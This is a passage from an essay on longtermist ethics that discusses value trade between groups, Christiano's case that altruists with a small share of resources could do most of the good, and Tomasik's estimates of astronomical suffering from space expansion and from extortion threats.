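People with different values might reach a very good future by trading. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best and act on it, but they are more hopeful about such trades. For example, one group might want a common-sense utopia and another as many happy lives as possible. If the first took the Milky Way and the second took every other reachable galaxy, each would get nearly everything it wanted.

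Shulman and Bostrom give figures for a similar compromise, in which humans keep 0.01 per cent of resources and the rest goes to digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing very efficiently. Someone maximising total wellbeing would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving those minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because the economy would be so rich. By the same reasoning, uploads with a millionth of the reachable universe would not be poor, since they would own the equivalent of 20,000 galaxies.

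A small share is acceptable here because someone else fills the rest of the universe with good lives, but in the profit-driven economy the rest goes to whatever reinvests the most. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves list, among the obstacles to a great future, the possibility that evolutionary forces will determine the outcome rather than anyone's choice.

Trade also helps less when two groups each want to fill the universe with their own ideal kind of mind. They may do little better than dividing it in half. They gain more if they can agree on a mind that satisfies both groups, such as one that is very blissful and very wise. If only a few people hold power, some valuable aims may have nobody to bargain for them. Even so, the possibility of trade helped make MacAskill more optimistic. He used to think that, if humanity survived, the future would achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential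 on average, and he now says 5 to 10 per cent.

### Could 1 per cent do most of the good?

In his 2013 essay arguing for patience, Christiano suspected that altruists would produce most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. That would require them to do more than 99 times as much good per unit of resources as everyone else. He admitted that his argument for this was rough, but he gave two reasons. Selfish people may make themselves comfortable without creating many other happy people, and they have little reason to ensure that later generations can enjoy life.

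Suppose altruists do 1,000 times as much good per unit of resources as everyone else. With 1 per cent of resources, they produce about 91 per cent of all the value that exists, but the total is only about 1.1 per cent of what altruists could have produced with all the resources. Christiano's estimate is therefore compatible with Bostrom's disaster. If the other 99 per cent of resources is machinery that feels nothing, altruists produce all the value because nobody else produces any.

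Christiano expected altruists to eventually control much more than 1 per cent. As people get richer, they may turn to helping others once they can buy everything they want for themselves. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think billionaires' current behaviour is weak evidence against this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at 5 per cent, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

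### What fills the rest

In the scenario so far, the machines that own almost everything feel nothing, so they waste resources but harm nobody. It would be much worse if some of them suffered. Moorhouse describes people who would be satisfied if their own "neck of the woods" went well, but even they need the rest of the future to contain nothing morally repugnant.

The writer Brian Tomasik thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that expansion into space by humans or their descendants would increase suffering. His estimate, in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011, last updated July 2019), does not count happiness or anything else of value.

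Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, where many would die painfully soon after birth. Researchers might simulate evolution, or armies might simulate battles, in enough detail that the simulated creatures felt pain. Useful software might learn through something like pain, and its owners might keep it because it was profitable. Tomasik calls such programs "suffering subroutines". His most general argument is that life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured the rest could run vastly more minds. Unless suffering was extremely rare among them, total suffering would increase.

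This argument makes 70 per cent seem almost cautious, because nearly any large increase in the number of minds brings more suffering, just as population growth has brought more toothaches. For the same reason, the figure is weak evidence about whether expansion would be bad overall. Tomasik thinks expansion could plausibly increase happiness too, and he gives about a 30 per cent chance that technological development will prevent more suffering than it causes.

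Tomasik considers whether human expansion might at least prevent less compassionate aliens from settling the same region of space. In one illustration, he supposes that human expansion causes half as much suffering as alien expansion if humane values stay in control, but just as much if they lose control, which has a 50 per cent chance. Human expansion then reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the region is above 75 per cent. He still doesn't recommend trying to stop human expansion, because he thinks somebody would go ahead anyway and that people worried about suffering would achieve more by accepting it in return for safeguards.

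If even a tiny share of the remaining resources ran miserable minds, their suffering could match all the happiness of the ten billion uploads. One millionth of the machines' resources would be enough to run about ten billion such minds, if each used as much as an upload. People who think that extra happy lives add less and less value can worry fairly little about the uploads' small share, but they should be especially worried about this suffering. Their view is plausible for happy lives, but it is much harder to believe that the trillionth victim of torture matters less than the first.

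Shulman and Bostrom think any compromise should include measures against the mass production of misery, because humanity can flourish without it. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a minority who care about digital minds could pay others to treat those minds better, if the cost were low enough. Suppose the uploads own a millionth as much as the machines' owners. If preventing the suffering cost the owners one ten-millionth of their resources, the uploads could cover it with a tenth of their wealth. If it cost 1 per cent, the uploads would need about 10,000 times everything they owned. If they had bargained while they still owned half of all resources, the same 1 per cent would have cost them only a hundredth of their wealth.

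Offering to pay could also invite threats. Somebody who didn't care about suffering could threaten to create miserable minds unless the uploads handed over more of their resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that carrying out even a few of these threats could destroy much of the future's value, and they aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.
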